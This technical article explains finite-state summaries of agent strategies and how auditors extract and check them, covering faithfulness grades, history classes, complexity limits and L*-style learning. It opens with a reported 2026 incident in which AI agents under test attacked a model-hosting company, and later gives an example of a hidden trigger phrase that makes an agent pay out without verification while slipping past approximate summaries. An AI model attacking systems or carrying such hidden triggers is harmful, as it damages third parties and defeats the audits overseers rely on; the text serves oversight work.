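# Finite-state summaries of learned agent strategies: computing them, checking them, and the limits of both

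## What a finite-state summary of a strategy is

A finite-state summary is a small machine, with a handful of memory states, that describes how a trained agent chooses its actions. The practical need for such summaries became clear after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. There were about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files to examine, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators missed for some time.

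A person can read a machine with two or ten states from end to end, and a program can search it for violations of a rule, but neither is possible with a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. However, the machine is separate from the agent, so a fact about one carries over to the other only if they match in a sense that has to be defined.

### Strategies, histories and hidden states

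A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every history of observations and actions. Reinforcement-learning papers call it a policy. Randour (2025) points out in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that the definition does not limit the length of the history. A strategy is therefore in general an infinite object, with a separate entry for each of infinitely many histories.

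The past matters because most agents work under partial observability, meaning that their observations do not fully reveal the state of their environment. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a finite set of hidden states, a start state, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a set of observations, the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and a reward for each state and action. Because the agent never receives the hidden state, its strategy is a function from observation histories $(z_1, a_1, z_2, \dots, z_t)$ to probabilities over actions. The strategy must therefore assign the same action probabilities after any two runs with the same observations and actions, even if their hidden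 states differ, as *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) explains.

An agent that observes the full state does not need memory to act optimally, because some optimal strategy always takes the same action in the same state. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 1999) contrasts this with the POMDP case, where the best strategy may depend on the complete history.

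### The controller, and a refund agent

A finite-state controller, also called a Mealy machine, consists of a finite set $Q$ of memory states, a start state $q_0$, a next-state function $\delta$ and an output function $\lambda$. In memory state $q_t$, it reads the observation $z_t$, outputs the action $a_t = \lambda(q_t, z_t)$ and moves to $q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, z_t)$. The past affects the next decision only through $q_t$, so if two histories lead to the same memory state, the controller will choose the same actions after both, given the same later observations.

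For example, an agent might handle refunds for a shop. The summary is written in a finite set of labels, called its alphabet. The alphabet has three observations: *request* (the customer wants money back), *verified* (a check has confirmed the purchase) and *other* (anything else). The actions are *ask* for proof, *reply* and *refund*. The controller has two memory states: U (unverified), where it starts, and V (verified).

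| Memory state | request | other | verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (start) | ask, stay in U | reply, stay in U | reply, go to V |
| V | refund, go to U | reply, stay in V | reply, stay in V |

The shop's rule is that the agent gives no refund without a verification since the last refund.

Suppose the controller starts in memory state U and receives the observations request, other, verified, other, request, request. The first observation, request, produces *ask*, and the second, other, produces *reply*. Both leave the controller in U. The third, verified, produces *reply* and moves the controller to V. The fourth, other, produces *reply* and leaves it in V. The fifth, request, produces *refund* and moves the controller back to U, so the sixth, also a request, produces *ask*.

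The first and fifth observations are identical, and the second memory state is needed only so that the controller can respond to them with different actions. A deterministic controller with one state would answer every request the same way, so it would either break the rule or never give a refund in reply to a request. Two states are enough because two verifications in a row still permit only one refund, so the controller doesn't need to count them.

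The table is enough to confirm that this controller keeps the rule. The only cell containing a refund belongs to V, the controller can enter V only through a verification, and issuing the refund takes it out of V. Model checking does this kind of inspection by algorithm, on machines too large to read. But the proof covers only the table. If the agent is a language model, something also has to convert free text into the three labels, and "my parcel never came, sort it out" could be labeled *request* or *other*. Analyzing the machine won't reveal a mistake in that labeling, because the labeling happens outside the machine.

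Meuleau and colleagues treat every strategy as a graph of memory states, which may be infinite. A strategy that acts differently after every history, for example, is an infinite tree with a branch for each history. A finite controller cannot distinguish an unlimited number of histories, but it can remember an event from arbitrarily far back, as V does with a verification that came a thousand messages ago.

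### Randomness, and what counts as a state

In a stochastic controller, the output and next-state functions return probabilities. In Hibbard and colleagues' version, the output function gives the probability of each action from the memory state and the observation, and the next-state function also depends on the action taken. If $b(q)$ is the probability that the controller is in memory state $q$, given the history so far, then the probability of action $a$ on observation $z$ is $\sum_q b(q)\,\lambda(a \mid q, z)$.

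The strategies a finite-state machine can represent depend on which of its parts are random. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) compares controllers with a random start state, random outputs, random memory updates, and every combination of these. Its simplest example is a player who flips a coin in each round to choose between two actions. A machine with random outputs needs only one memory state to represent this strategy. If only the start state is random, no finite machine can represent it, because the player would have to draw one of infinitely many fixed action sequences before the first move, and infinitely many of those sequences need infinite memory. Random updates combined with either a random start state or random outputs can produce every behaviour that all three together can. A summary of an agent that samples its actions should therefore state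 which parts of the machine are random.

The meaning of "deterministic" varies. Here, a controller is deterministic if its two functions each return a single value. Hibbard and colleagues call a controller deterministic if each memory state has exactly one successor regardless of the observation, even if its outputs are random. By their definition the refund controller is not deterministic, because it leaves U on one observation and stays there on the others.

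The number of states also depends on the convention, so calling a summary "two-state" means little unless the type of machine is specified. Meuleau and colleagues attach actions to the nodes of the graph instead of the moves between them. In that form the refund agent needs four nodes, rather than two, for the same behaviour: one that asks, one that refunds, and two that reply, because what the agent does after a reply depends on whether verification has happened. Randour, who regards simplicity as strongly correlated with explainability, argues that the usual sense of what is simple is partly a side effect of choosing Mealy machines.

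### Two things called nondeterminism

An environment is nondeterministic if an action has several possible outcomes and no probabilities are given for them. *Deception, Delay, and Detection of Strategies* (2019) writes such an action as an arrow from one state to a set of possible next states, and calls the action stochastic when that set comes with a probability distribution. For the refund agent, the customer's next message is nondeterministic if the auditor does not estimate how often customers lie. A rule proved in that setting holds against every customer, including a malicious one who has studied the agent. However, the auditor cannot give a probability of failure, because the model contains no probabilities.

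A controller is nondeterministic if it allows several outputs, or several next memory states, at the same point. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) calls this kind of controller a multi-strategy, which permits the agent to take any action from a given set in each state. A multi-strategy is sound for a property if every ordinary strategy that takes only permitted actions satisfies the property.

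Say the refund summary permits both *ask* and *reply* on a request in U. It is now vaguer about the agent, yet the refund rule still holds however the agent chooses, so for that rule the vagueness is harmless. If the summary permits both *ask* and *refund* in the same cell, the rule fails for some agent that fits the summary, though possibly not for the agent under audit. A designer is free to settle such open choices in favour of the goal. An auditor has to assume that they can go either way. (A blank cell, for which the summary's source fixes no action, is a different matter again.)

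### Four grades of faithfulness

*Agreement on all histories* is the strictest grade. The summary gives the same action as the agent, or the same action probabilities, after every finite sequence over the alphabet, whether or not that sequence could occur. Anything true of the summary's choices is then true of the agent's in any environment that uses the same alphabet.

*Agreement on possible histories* drops the sequences that the environment rules out. If the shop's system sends *verified* only after the agent has asked for proof, no session can open with *verified*, and the summary may be wrong about what the agent would do there. Main and Randour have a closely related notion, outcome-equivalence. Two strategies are outcome-equivalent if, against any opponent and from any start state, they produce the same probability distribution over plays. They prove that this holds exactly when the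 two strategies agree after every history consistent with one of them, that is, every history in which that strategy gives each of its own past actions a positive probability. The proof is short. The probability of a history is a product,

$$\Pr(h) = \prod_k \sigma(a_k \mid h_k)\cdot \Pr(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k),$$

where the first factor comes from whichever player moves at that step and the second from the environment. If the two strategies agree on all consistent histories, every factor matches up to the first action to which both give probability zero, and from there on both products are zero. Conversely, dividing the probability of a longer history by that of a shorter one recovers the strategy's own factor.

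This grade suits most audits because it covers only situations that can arise. But the result then depends on a description of the environment. If the shop later starts accepting customers whom a partner has already verified, sessions can open with *verified*, and the old guarantee does not cover those sessions.

*Agreement up to a stated error* allows the summary to be wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, under a stated distribution of histories. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for this grade when it builds controllers whose decisions match those of a recurrent neural network as closely as possible on sampled training trajectories. An error of 1% per step allows a disagreement in up to half of all fifty-step sessions. The error can also be small when the summary is wrong about an important case, if that case is rare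 under the distribution. Suppose the refund agent pays without verification whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and the phrase turns up once in ten thousand steps. The two-state table is then 99.99% accurate but wrong about the rule it was meant to settle.

*Agreement in task results only* requires the controller to do the job as well as the agent, by any method. Meuleau and colleagues describe earlier searches for finite controllers whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, which is a similar standard but compares the controller with the optimum instead of the agent. Such a standard makes sense for someone who wants to run the small controller instead of the agent, but meeting it is very weak evidence about the agent. If the score is the share of verified customers who get their money, a controller that refunds everybody scores the same as the one in the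 table.

Agreement on all histories implies agreement on all possible histories, which implies zero error under any given distribution over possible histories. The effect of errors on task results depends on session length. If a session has at most $T$ steps and its score lies between 0 and 1, a per-step error of $\varepsilon$, measured on the agent's own sessions, changes the average score by at most $T\varepsilon$. With fifty steps and a 1% error, the bound is 0.5, which is a weak guarantee. None of these implications holds in reverse.

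### What the complexity classes mean in practice

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. The terms that bear on summaries are these:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps polynomial in the input size, and in practice these usually remain manageable as the machines grow.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, so finding an answer may take a vast search but confirming one is cheap.
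- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and for the hardest of them the known methods can take exponentially long.
- EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and for its hardest problems even the storage outgrows any computer at moderate input sizes.
- A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would be a fast method for them all.
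- A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it, which fixes its difficulty from both sides.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs, so one has to narrow the question or put up with a method that sometimes gives no answer.

Each of the four classes contains the ones before it. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even that P is smaller than PSPACE. But *Critical Observability for Automata and Petri Nets* (2018) notes that an EXPSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time or polynomial-space algorithm, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

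The number of possible controllers grows quickly with the number of memory states, observations and actions. With two memory states, three observations and three actions, each of the six cells in the refund table has six possible fillings, which makes 46,656 tables, and a laptop can try them all. With ten memory states, ten observations and five actions, there are about $10^{170}$ tables. Some methods are better than trying every table, but Meuleau and colleagues report that finding the best finite controller of a given size for a POMDP is NP-hard. Without the size limit, finding an optimal POMDP strategy is undecidable, according to *Model Repair Revamped*.

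These are worst-case results, so an auditor should not expect a method that works quickly on every agent, though a particular agent may still be an easy case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard example, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. This problem is NP-complete, yet known algorithms are fast on large families of the instances people care about.

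For any given agent, there are three questions: whether a small summary exists at the required grade of faithfulness, whether anyone can find it with reasonable effort, and whether anyone can check it against the agent. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A small summary may exist even if no feasible search would find it. A summary that comes from a lucky guess, or from an AI analyst of the kind that Wijk and colleagues could not fully trust, can still be good if it passes a check that does not depend on where it came from.

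## When a small summary exists

A deterministic strategy has a small summary that agrees with it on all histories exactly when those histories fall into a small number of classes. Two histories are in the same class if the strategy acts the same way after both, whatever follows. The smallest controller has one memory state for each class. This is the controller version of the Myhill-Nerode theorem about finite automata, which are finite-state machines that accept or reject strings of symbols.

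### Counting classes of histories

Under a deterministic strategy $\sigma$, the observations so far already fix the actions so far, so one can write a history as a sequence of observations alone. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if

$$\sigma(hw) = \sigma(h'w) \quad \text{for every non-empty sequence of observations } w,$$

where $hw$ means $h$ followed by $w$. The smallest controller has as many memory states as there are classes of equivalent histories, and the proof has two halves.

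No controller that implements the strategy can have fewer memory states than there are classes of equivalent histories. If $h$ and $h'$ lead to the same memory state, the controller acts the same way after both, whatever comes next, so they are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different memory states.

A controller with exactly that many states also exists, because the classes can serve as its memory states. It starts in the class of the empty history. When it is in the class of $h$ and observes $z$, it outputs $\sigma(hz)$ and moves to the class of $hz$. The choice of $h$ within the class doesn't matter, because equivalent histories get the same action on $z$ and remain equivalent after it. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite controller agrees with the strategy.

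The refund agent has two classes of histories. The first contains the histories with a verification since the last refund, and the second contains the rest, including the empty history. The continuation *request* separates the classes, since the agent then refunds if the history is in the first class and asks if it is in the second. No continuation separates two histories in the same class. For example, the agent acts identically after "verified" and "verified, verified, other" when the same continuation follows both.

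A small change to the agent's rule makes a finite summary impossible. Suppose verifications accumulate, so that three verifications allow three refunds. After $i$ verifications the agent grants exactly $i$ of the requests that follow, so each value of $i$ gives a different class, and there are infinitely many classes. If the agent stops counting at 20, there are 21 classes, one for each count from 0 to 20.

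An auditor can use the first half of the proof without knowing the strategy. If the auditor has 50 histories and, for each pair, a continuation after which the agent acts differently, then any summary with fewer than 50 states gets at least one of the agent's actions wrong. Tests alone can't establish a matching upper bound, because two histories that look equivalent after every continuation of length ten may lead to different actions after one of length eleven.

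### A simple agent with a billion states

An agent reads one bit per step and outputs the bit it read $n$ steps earlier, or 0 during the first $n$ steps. Its next $n$ outputs are the last $n$ bits it read, in order, and its later outputs depend only on bits it has yet to read. Two histories are therefore in the same class exactly when their last $n$ bits match, with a shorter history treated as if it had zeros in front. So there are exactly $2^n$ classes, which is 1,024 for $n = 10$ and 1,073,741,824 for $n = 30$.

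Nobody could read a table with a billion rows, yet the agent is easy to describe. It keeps a buffer of $n$ bits, outputs the oldest bit, drops it and adds the new one:

$$(b_1, \dots, b_n),\ z \;\longmapsto\; \text{output } b_1, \text{ keep } (b_2, \dots, b_n, z).$$

The number of states measures how many situations the agent has to distinguish, not the length of its shortest description. For this agent, the two differ almost as much as they can.

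### Upper bounds for neural networks

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. If the hidden state has $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each, it can take at most $2^{kD}$ values. The next value depends only on the current value and the new input, so the network is already a finite-state machine with at most $2^{kD}$ states, as *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes in passing. For a modest network with $D = 64$ and $k = 8$, the bound is $2^{512}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{154}$.

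A recurrent network with 512 bits of hidden state has at most $2^{512}$ states, so it has a finite summary, but this bound is too large to show that a small one exists. A network of this size that has learned the refund strategy has only two classes of equivalent states, because most of its hidden states either never occur or lead to the same behaviour as others. The bound cannot be lowered for recurrent networks in general, because a network could use the same 512 bits to store its last 512 input bits and output each one 512 steps after receiving it, which requires all $2^{512}$ states.

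A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has the whole history as its input at every step, and its attention layers let each position in the text draw on other positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with fixed precision, meaning a constant number of bits per value, in which each attention step copies from only the position with the highest score. Every such transformer has an equivalent automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger, and they prove that some transformers need an automaton that large. These results concern machines that accept or reject strings, but they also apply to strategies. An agent that takes one action when the transformer accepts the history so far, and another when it rejects, needs at least half as many memory states as the smallest equivalent automaton.

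The proof constructs a transformer, of size polynomial in $n$, that can verify a counter running up to $2^{2^n}$. The transformer checks a long string in which every cell carries an $n$-bit address. One attention step compares each address with the previous one and confirms that it has gone up by one. A full run of addresses, from all zeros to all ones, makes a row of $2^n$ cells, which can hold a $2^n$-bit number. The string consists of many such rows, each recording one moment in the run of a counting machine. To check that a row follows correctly from the row before it, the transformer compares each cell with the cell at the same address in the previous row, which may be exponentially far back in the string. Attention finds that cell in one step by giving the highest score to the most recent position with the same address.

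A number with $2^n$ bits takes about $2^{2^n}$ increments to count from all zeros to all ones, so the shortest string that the transformer accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. An automaton that accepts anything accepts some string shorter than its number of states, because a longer path must visit some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter accepted string. The automaton therefore needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states. For $n = 10$ that is about $10^{308}$. By the $2^{kD}$ bound, a recurrent network for the same task needs at least $2^n$ bits of hidden state, so it is also exponentially larger than the transformer.

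The lower bound is about one family of transformers, with one member for each $n$, that Bergsträßer and colleagues built by hand. It rules out a general method that turns every small transformer into a small automaton. It does not imply that any particular trained model lacks a small summary, and a transformer trained to handle refunds may well have two classes. They leave open whether training ever produces such compact counters, and whether the result extends to softmax attention, the kind in common use, in which each position blends information from many others. (They also show that deciding whether two of their transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which matters for checking a summary.)

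The transformer for $n = 10$ rejects every string shorter than $10^{308}$ symbols, which includes every string anyone will ever give it. A one-state machine that always rejects agrees with it on all of these strings, so an auditor who only cares about sessions of realistic length needs only one state. The enormous automaton is needed only to match the transformer on longer strings, which will never occur. By contrast, the 30-step delay needs all of its billion classes even for sessions of sixty steps.

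### What the auditor's choices change

The auditor chooses the alphabet, but merging observation labels gives a smaller machine only if the merged labels hide something the agent was reacting to. If the agent's actions depend only on the merged labels, the number of classes stays the same, because every continuation in the old alphabet has a counterpart in the new one. The table then has fewer columns but the same number of rows.

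Suppose an agent tracks 20 orders separately and refunds an order only after that order has been verified. If each order has its own *verified* and *request* labels, any subset of the 20 may be verified at any time, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 classes. If the auditor merges these labels into one *verified* and one *request*, then after a single verification the agent refunds some requests and asks for proof on others, depending on an order number that is no longer in the alphabet. Two states are enough only if the summary is nondeterministic and permits both *ask* and *refund* in the same cell, and such a summary can't be used to check whether each refund went to a verified order.

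Merging actions can remove states. If the refund agent greets the customer only in its first message, it needs a third state when "reply with greeting" and "reply" are separate labels. An auditor who doesn't care about greetings can merge the two labels and return to two states. Researchers have built machines with 7 to 43 states from the logs of language-model agents, and these counts depend on the choice of labels as well as the agent.

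A weaker grade of faithfulness can greatly reduce the number of states needed. Suppose the shop's website forwards a request only when it has verified the customer since the last refund. Every request that can occur then gets a refund, so one state is enough for agreement on possible histories. That one-state machine refunds every request, so it becomes dangerously wrong if the website starts forwarding requests without this verification. Allowing a stated error can reduce the number of states even more. If the bits that the 30-step delay agent reads are 1 on only 1% of steps, a one-state machine that always outputs 0 is right at least 99% of the time, but it is wrong every time the agent outputs a 1.

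Counting classes is also unreliable for finding the smallest machine when some histories are impossible. A history that no request can follow is compatible with one after which the agent refunds and with one after which it asks, but those two are not compatible with each other. Compatibility therefore doesn't sort histories into classes, and finding the smallest machine requires choosing which histories to merge.

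*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a version of the criterion for POMDPs with at most $T$ steps. Given a family of test controllers with at most $m$ memory states, two observation histories of the same length are equivalent if every controller in the family would face the same distribution of future observations after either one. By Nixon's theorem, merging equivalent histories gives the smallest history-based model, measured by the number of history classes, that preserves the distribution of observations for every controller in the family, and this model is unique up to renaming.

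The number of classes in this setting is always finite because the number of histories is finite. With ten observations and five steps there are at most 111,111 classes, and with three observations at most 364. A smaller family of test controllers can only merge more histories, so it may miss real differences. Nixon gives an example in which the two fixed strategies "always A" and "always B" cannot separate two histories, but a controller that flips a coin between A and B can. The guarantee is therefore limited by the choice of test family, and Nixon gives no polynomial-time method for computing the exact classes.

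Nixon's classes describe the environment as limited agents experience it, so the theorem doesn't directly give the size of a summary of an agent. But the criterion for strategies can be restricted in the same way, by comparing histories of equal length, considering only continuations that fit into the session, and letting the summary use the step number without counting it toward the summary's size. In a session of 40 steps, the 30-step delay agent repeats only the first ten bits it reads, so it has at most 1,024 classes at any step. In a session of 30 steps, it always outputs 0 and has one class. The accumulating refund agent, which had no finite summary without this restriction, has at most 51 classes at any step of a 50-step session. Each of these summaries is no longer valid if the session runs longer.

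### Other ways to write a strategy down

The number of states also does not always reflect how simple a strategy is, and Randour gives examples in both directions. In one game, the player must go round a loop $N$ times to collect energy before taking a different move, and then start again. A Mealy machine needs $N + 1$ states for this, while an engineer would write a counter. In the other direction, two strategies can have one memory state each, even though one follows an obvious pattern and the other is an arbitrary list of moves. They count as equally simple because the measure ignores the size and structure of the output table. Randour proposes giving machines data structures such as counters, or using other formats entirely, though there is still little theory about those formats.

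No format can make every strategy short. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) shows this for plans, which are sequences of actions that lead from a start state to a goal. In its example, the plan has to step an $n$-bit counter from zero to its maximum, and at every step the planner may also set a spare switch on or off. The plan has $2^n - 1$ steps with two options each, so there are $2^{2^n-1}$ shortest plans. For $n = 10$ that makes $2^{1023}$ plans, but there are fewer than $2^{101}$ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so only a tiny fraction of the plans can have one. As $n$ grows, the share of plans with a description of polynomial length goes to zero, whether the format is an automaton, a program or anything else.

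That statement is about typical plans, though, and training does not pick strategies at random. The plan that always leaves the switch off solves the same problem and has a one-line description. But Bäckström and Jonsson prove that if a single algorithm could find such a convenient plan for every solvable problem, and produce each next action in polynomial time, then P would equal NP. Their proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem that always has a solution, but in which the first action of any plan commits the rest to proving either that the formula is satisfiable or that it isn't. A fast way to find the first action would therefore also be a fast way to solve an NP-complete problem. Reactive plans, which give an action for every state from which the goal is reachable, are closer to strategies. Bäckström and Jonsson recall an earlier result that these plans cannot in general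 be compact, efficient and correct all at once.

Most work on alternative formats deals with agents that observe the full state and, for many tasks, need no memory. Without memory, the controller has one memory state and an output table with a row for every state of the environment, perhaps hundreds of thousands of rows. A decision tree replaces the table with a series of tests such as $x \le 2$, each leading to another test or to an action. In Randour's example, a robot heads for the centre of a square grid. The table grows with the area of the grid, but the same small tree works for a grid of any size.

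*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces small decision trees for strategies in Markov decision processes, which are like POMDPs except that the agent sees the state. The tree may choose different actions from the original strategy, as long as its expected result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, which the tool confirms with a model checker. In one example, a robot crosses a slippery hillside to a repair site. An exact tree for the optimal strategy has 33 nodes, or 21 if it leaves out states where the choice doesn't matter. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the tree has 5 nodes, which amount to "go up to the edge, then right, then down". Across 38 benchmarks, the best tree had at most 15 nodes in 15 cases with $\varepsilon = 0$, 28 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 30 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$, 18 of the trees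 were a single node, meaning the agent takes one named action whenever it is available and otherwise picks at random.

These reductions are large, but they meet only the weakest grade of faithfulness, agreement in task results. The tool also starts from strategies that a solver computed from a known model, so the numbers are not evidence about trained networks.

Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, convert a decision tree into a predicate decision diagram by putting its tests in a fixed order and merging identical subtrees, so that a repeated pattern of decisions appears only once. The diagram gives the same output as the original strategy table for every state in that table. On 25 benchmark controllers, the diagrams were on average 16% smaller than the trees and 77% smaller than older diagrams that split every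 number into bits. For a ten-room heating controller, the tree had 8,648 decision nodes and the diagram had 344. But on nine of the benchmarks the diagram was larger than the tree, by 46% in the worst case, because it must keep the same test order in every branch, while a tree can vary it.

Both groups tested their methods on the Pnueli-Zuck protocol, in which five processes compete for a shared resource. To reproduce the solver's strategy exactly, Chakraborty and colleagues needed 85,685 decision nodes with a tree, 72,192 with a predicate diagram and 59,217 with an older type of diagram that splits numbers into bits. Kinská and colleagues needed a tree with only one node, because the protocol reaches its goal with probability 1 from every reachable state if the scheduler follows one simple rule. Nearly all of the solver's choices therefore made no difference to the result. The one-node tree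 explains the task well, but an auditor who wants to know what this particular strategy does would need one of the three much larger exact versions.

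## Extracting a summary from a trained recurrent policy

Summarising a trained recurrent network means turning its hidden state, a list of unlabelled numbers, into a table of memory states. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s. Their methods differ mainly in whether they need access to the hidden state, the ability to run the network on any chosen input, or only a log of its behaviour. The basic techniques all date from before 2025. The Lexpop framework of 2026 builds on two of them and applies them to models with hundreds of thousands of states.

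### Rounding the network's memory

Quantised bottleneck extraction needs full access to the network and a simulator of its environment. Koul, Fern and Greydanus introduced it in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, and Carr, Jansen and Topcu, in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), adapted it to POMDPs. The procedure has four steps:

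1. Insert a small extra network between the recurrent layer and the output layer. It compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, so the memory can take at most $3^B$ values.
2. Run the modified network in the simulator. At each step, record the rounded memory, the action, the next observation and the next rounded memory.
3. Create one memory state for each rounded value that occurred, and fill in the next-state function from the records.
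4. Feed every pair of memory state and observation through the output layer to get the action probabilities.

The resulting controller has random outputs and deterministic memory updates. It has at most 27 states with $B = 3$ and at most 6,561 with $B = 8$, but a network usually visits far fewer.

Rounding can merge hidden states that the policy needs to keep separate. If a refund network's hidden states for "unverified" and "verified" round to the same values, the extracted controller has one memory state and treats every request alike. A larger $B$ makes this less likely. The extraction is also partly random, so repeated attempts on the same network can yield different controllers.

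Carr and colleagues placed the extraction inside a loop with a model checker. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives the clearest account of how the loop is steered. The model checker computes the probability that the controller satisfies a given requirement. If the probability is too low, the procedure collects the critical situations and computes the average entropy of the controller's action probabilities in them, scaled so that 0 means it always takes the same action and 1 means all actions are equally likely. A high average suggests that the network never learned what to do in those situations, so the procedure generates more training data and retrains it. A low average suggests that the controller needs more memory, so the procedure raises $B$ by one and extracts again.

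In a small example, an agent starts in one of three states that look identical and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-state controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3. This controller's entropy is zero, so the loop adds memory, and a two-state controller that alternates between moving up and down meets the requirement.

This loop suits building a controller, but an auditor can't use it unchanged because retraining replaces the agent under audit. The loop also repeats until a controller satisfies the requirement, which favours summaries that meet the requirement over summaries that match the agent's behaviour. Carr and colleagues note that the guarantees for the controller do not directly carry over to the network.

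They tested the method on small navigation tasks, with ten rounds of retraining on each. The table gives some of the results from the 2020 paper. The score is an expected cost in Maze and Grid, so lower is better, and the probability of reaching the target without a collision in Navigation.

| Benchmark | Memory states | Controller's score | Best score from a conventional solver | Time in seconds |
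|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 2 | 4.33 | 4.30 | 80 |
| Maze(5) | 3 | 13.29 | 12.04 | 160 |
| Grid(5) | 9 | 5.91 | 5.42 | 250 |
| Grid(25) | 16 | 35.32 | out of memory | 6,514 |
| Navigation(4) | 8 | 0.92 | 0.93 (a bound) | 160 |
| Navigation(20) | 9 | 0.98 | out of memory | 8,173 |

The controllers are small, and the method still worked on problems where the solvers ran out of memory. In the 2021 paper it also handled Navigation on a 30-by-30 grid, which took 17 hours. The claim that the results lie within 2% of the optimum is too generous, because the extracted controller's cost is 9% higher than that of the solver's strategy on Grid(5) and 10% higher on Maze(5).

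The worst results came from RockSample, where a rover can test rocks before it drills them. The training data came from a planner that assumes full knowledge of the environment and so never tests a rock, which meant the researchers had to force some tests into the data. On one version the controller earned 15.00 against the solver's 19.23. Neither paper reports the network's own score, the number that matters most to an auditor, so readers can't tell how much of that loss came from the network and how much from the extraction.

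### Learning by queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) uses two kinds of query and does not need to look inside the network. An output query submits a sequence of observations and gets back the agent's next action. An equivalence query submits a complete controller and gets back either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the controller and the agent differ. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied this approach to recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Output queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence.

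L* keeps a table with a row for each history it has tried and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the action the agent takes after the row's history followed by the column's continuation. If two rows differ, their histories belong to different classes.

For the refund agent, the table starts with the empty history and the columns *request*, *other* and *verified*. The first row is ask, reply, reply. L* then extends the history by each observation. The rows after *request* and *other* are the same as the first, but the row after *verified* is refund, reply, reply, so this history becomes a second state. L* extends it in the same way, and each of the three new rows matches one of the two existing states. After 21 output queries, the table defines the two-state refund controller.

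Some states can be distinguished only by columns with more than one observation. Suppose verifications accumulate up to a maximum of two. The histories "verified" and "verified, verified" have identical rows in a table with single-observation columns, because the next request gets a refund after either. L* therefore builds a controller with two states, and the equivalence query returns the counterexample "verified, verified, request, request", on which the agent refunds twice and the controller once. L* adds the endings of the counterexample as new columns. The two histories differ in the column "request, request", so L* adds a third state.

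With an exact equivalence check, L* comes with a strong guarantee. Let $n$ be the number of classes of histories. Histories in the same class always have the same row, so the table never has more than $n$ different rows, and every counterexample produces at least one new row. After at most $n - 1$ counterexamples, L* therefore ends with the smallest controller that agrees with the agent on all histories. If there are $k$ observations and no counterexample is longer than $m$ steps, the table has at most

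$$n(k+1)\,\bigl(k + m(n-1)\bigr)$$

cells, each of which takes one output query. For 100 classes, ten observations and counterexamples of 50 steps, that is about 5.5 million queries, which is feasible for a small network. For the agent that repeats its input after 30 steps, $n$ is over a billion and the method is hopeless.

L* needs an equivalence check, and no practical exact one is known for neural networks in general. It also needs outputs that are either the same or different. If a network refunds with probability 0.931 after one history and 0.932 after another, L* treats these as different outputs, and nearly every history can become its own state. Using only the most likely action or rounding the probabilities avoids this, but the summary then describes the simplified agent rather than the original.

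### Learning from a strategy table

An exact equivalence check is possible when the source strategy is a finite table. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, 2024) ran a version of L* on strategies that the model checker Storm had computed for known POMDPs. None of these strategies was a neural network. Each input table lists observation sequences with the action for each, and the check compares the proposed controller with the table.

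The list has two kinds of gap. Some observation sequences can't occur in the POMDP, and the algorithm marks them "don't care". Others can occur, but Storm stopped exploring before it reached them, so the algorithm marks them "don't know".

In one example, a robot in a two-by-two grid first receives a start signal, then moves right when it sees one colour and down when it sees another. L* treats "don't care" as an output like any other, so it finds three different rows. One specifies only the action after the start signal, another specifies only the two moves, and the last specifies nothing. No two rows conflict, so a final step merges them into a single state. Bork and colleagues merge rows only at the end because a later counterexample may separate rows that seemed compatible. Finding the best merge is also a hard problem. The merged controller agrees with the table on every sequence the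 table specifies, but its behaviour on impossible histories is arbitrary.

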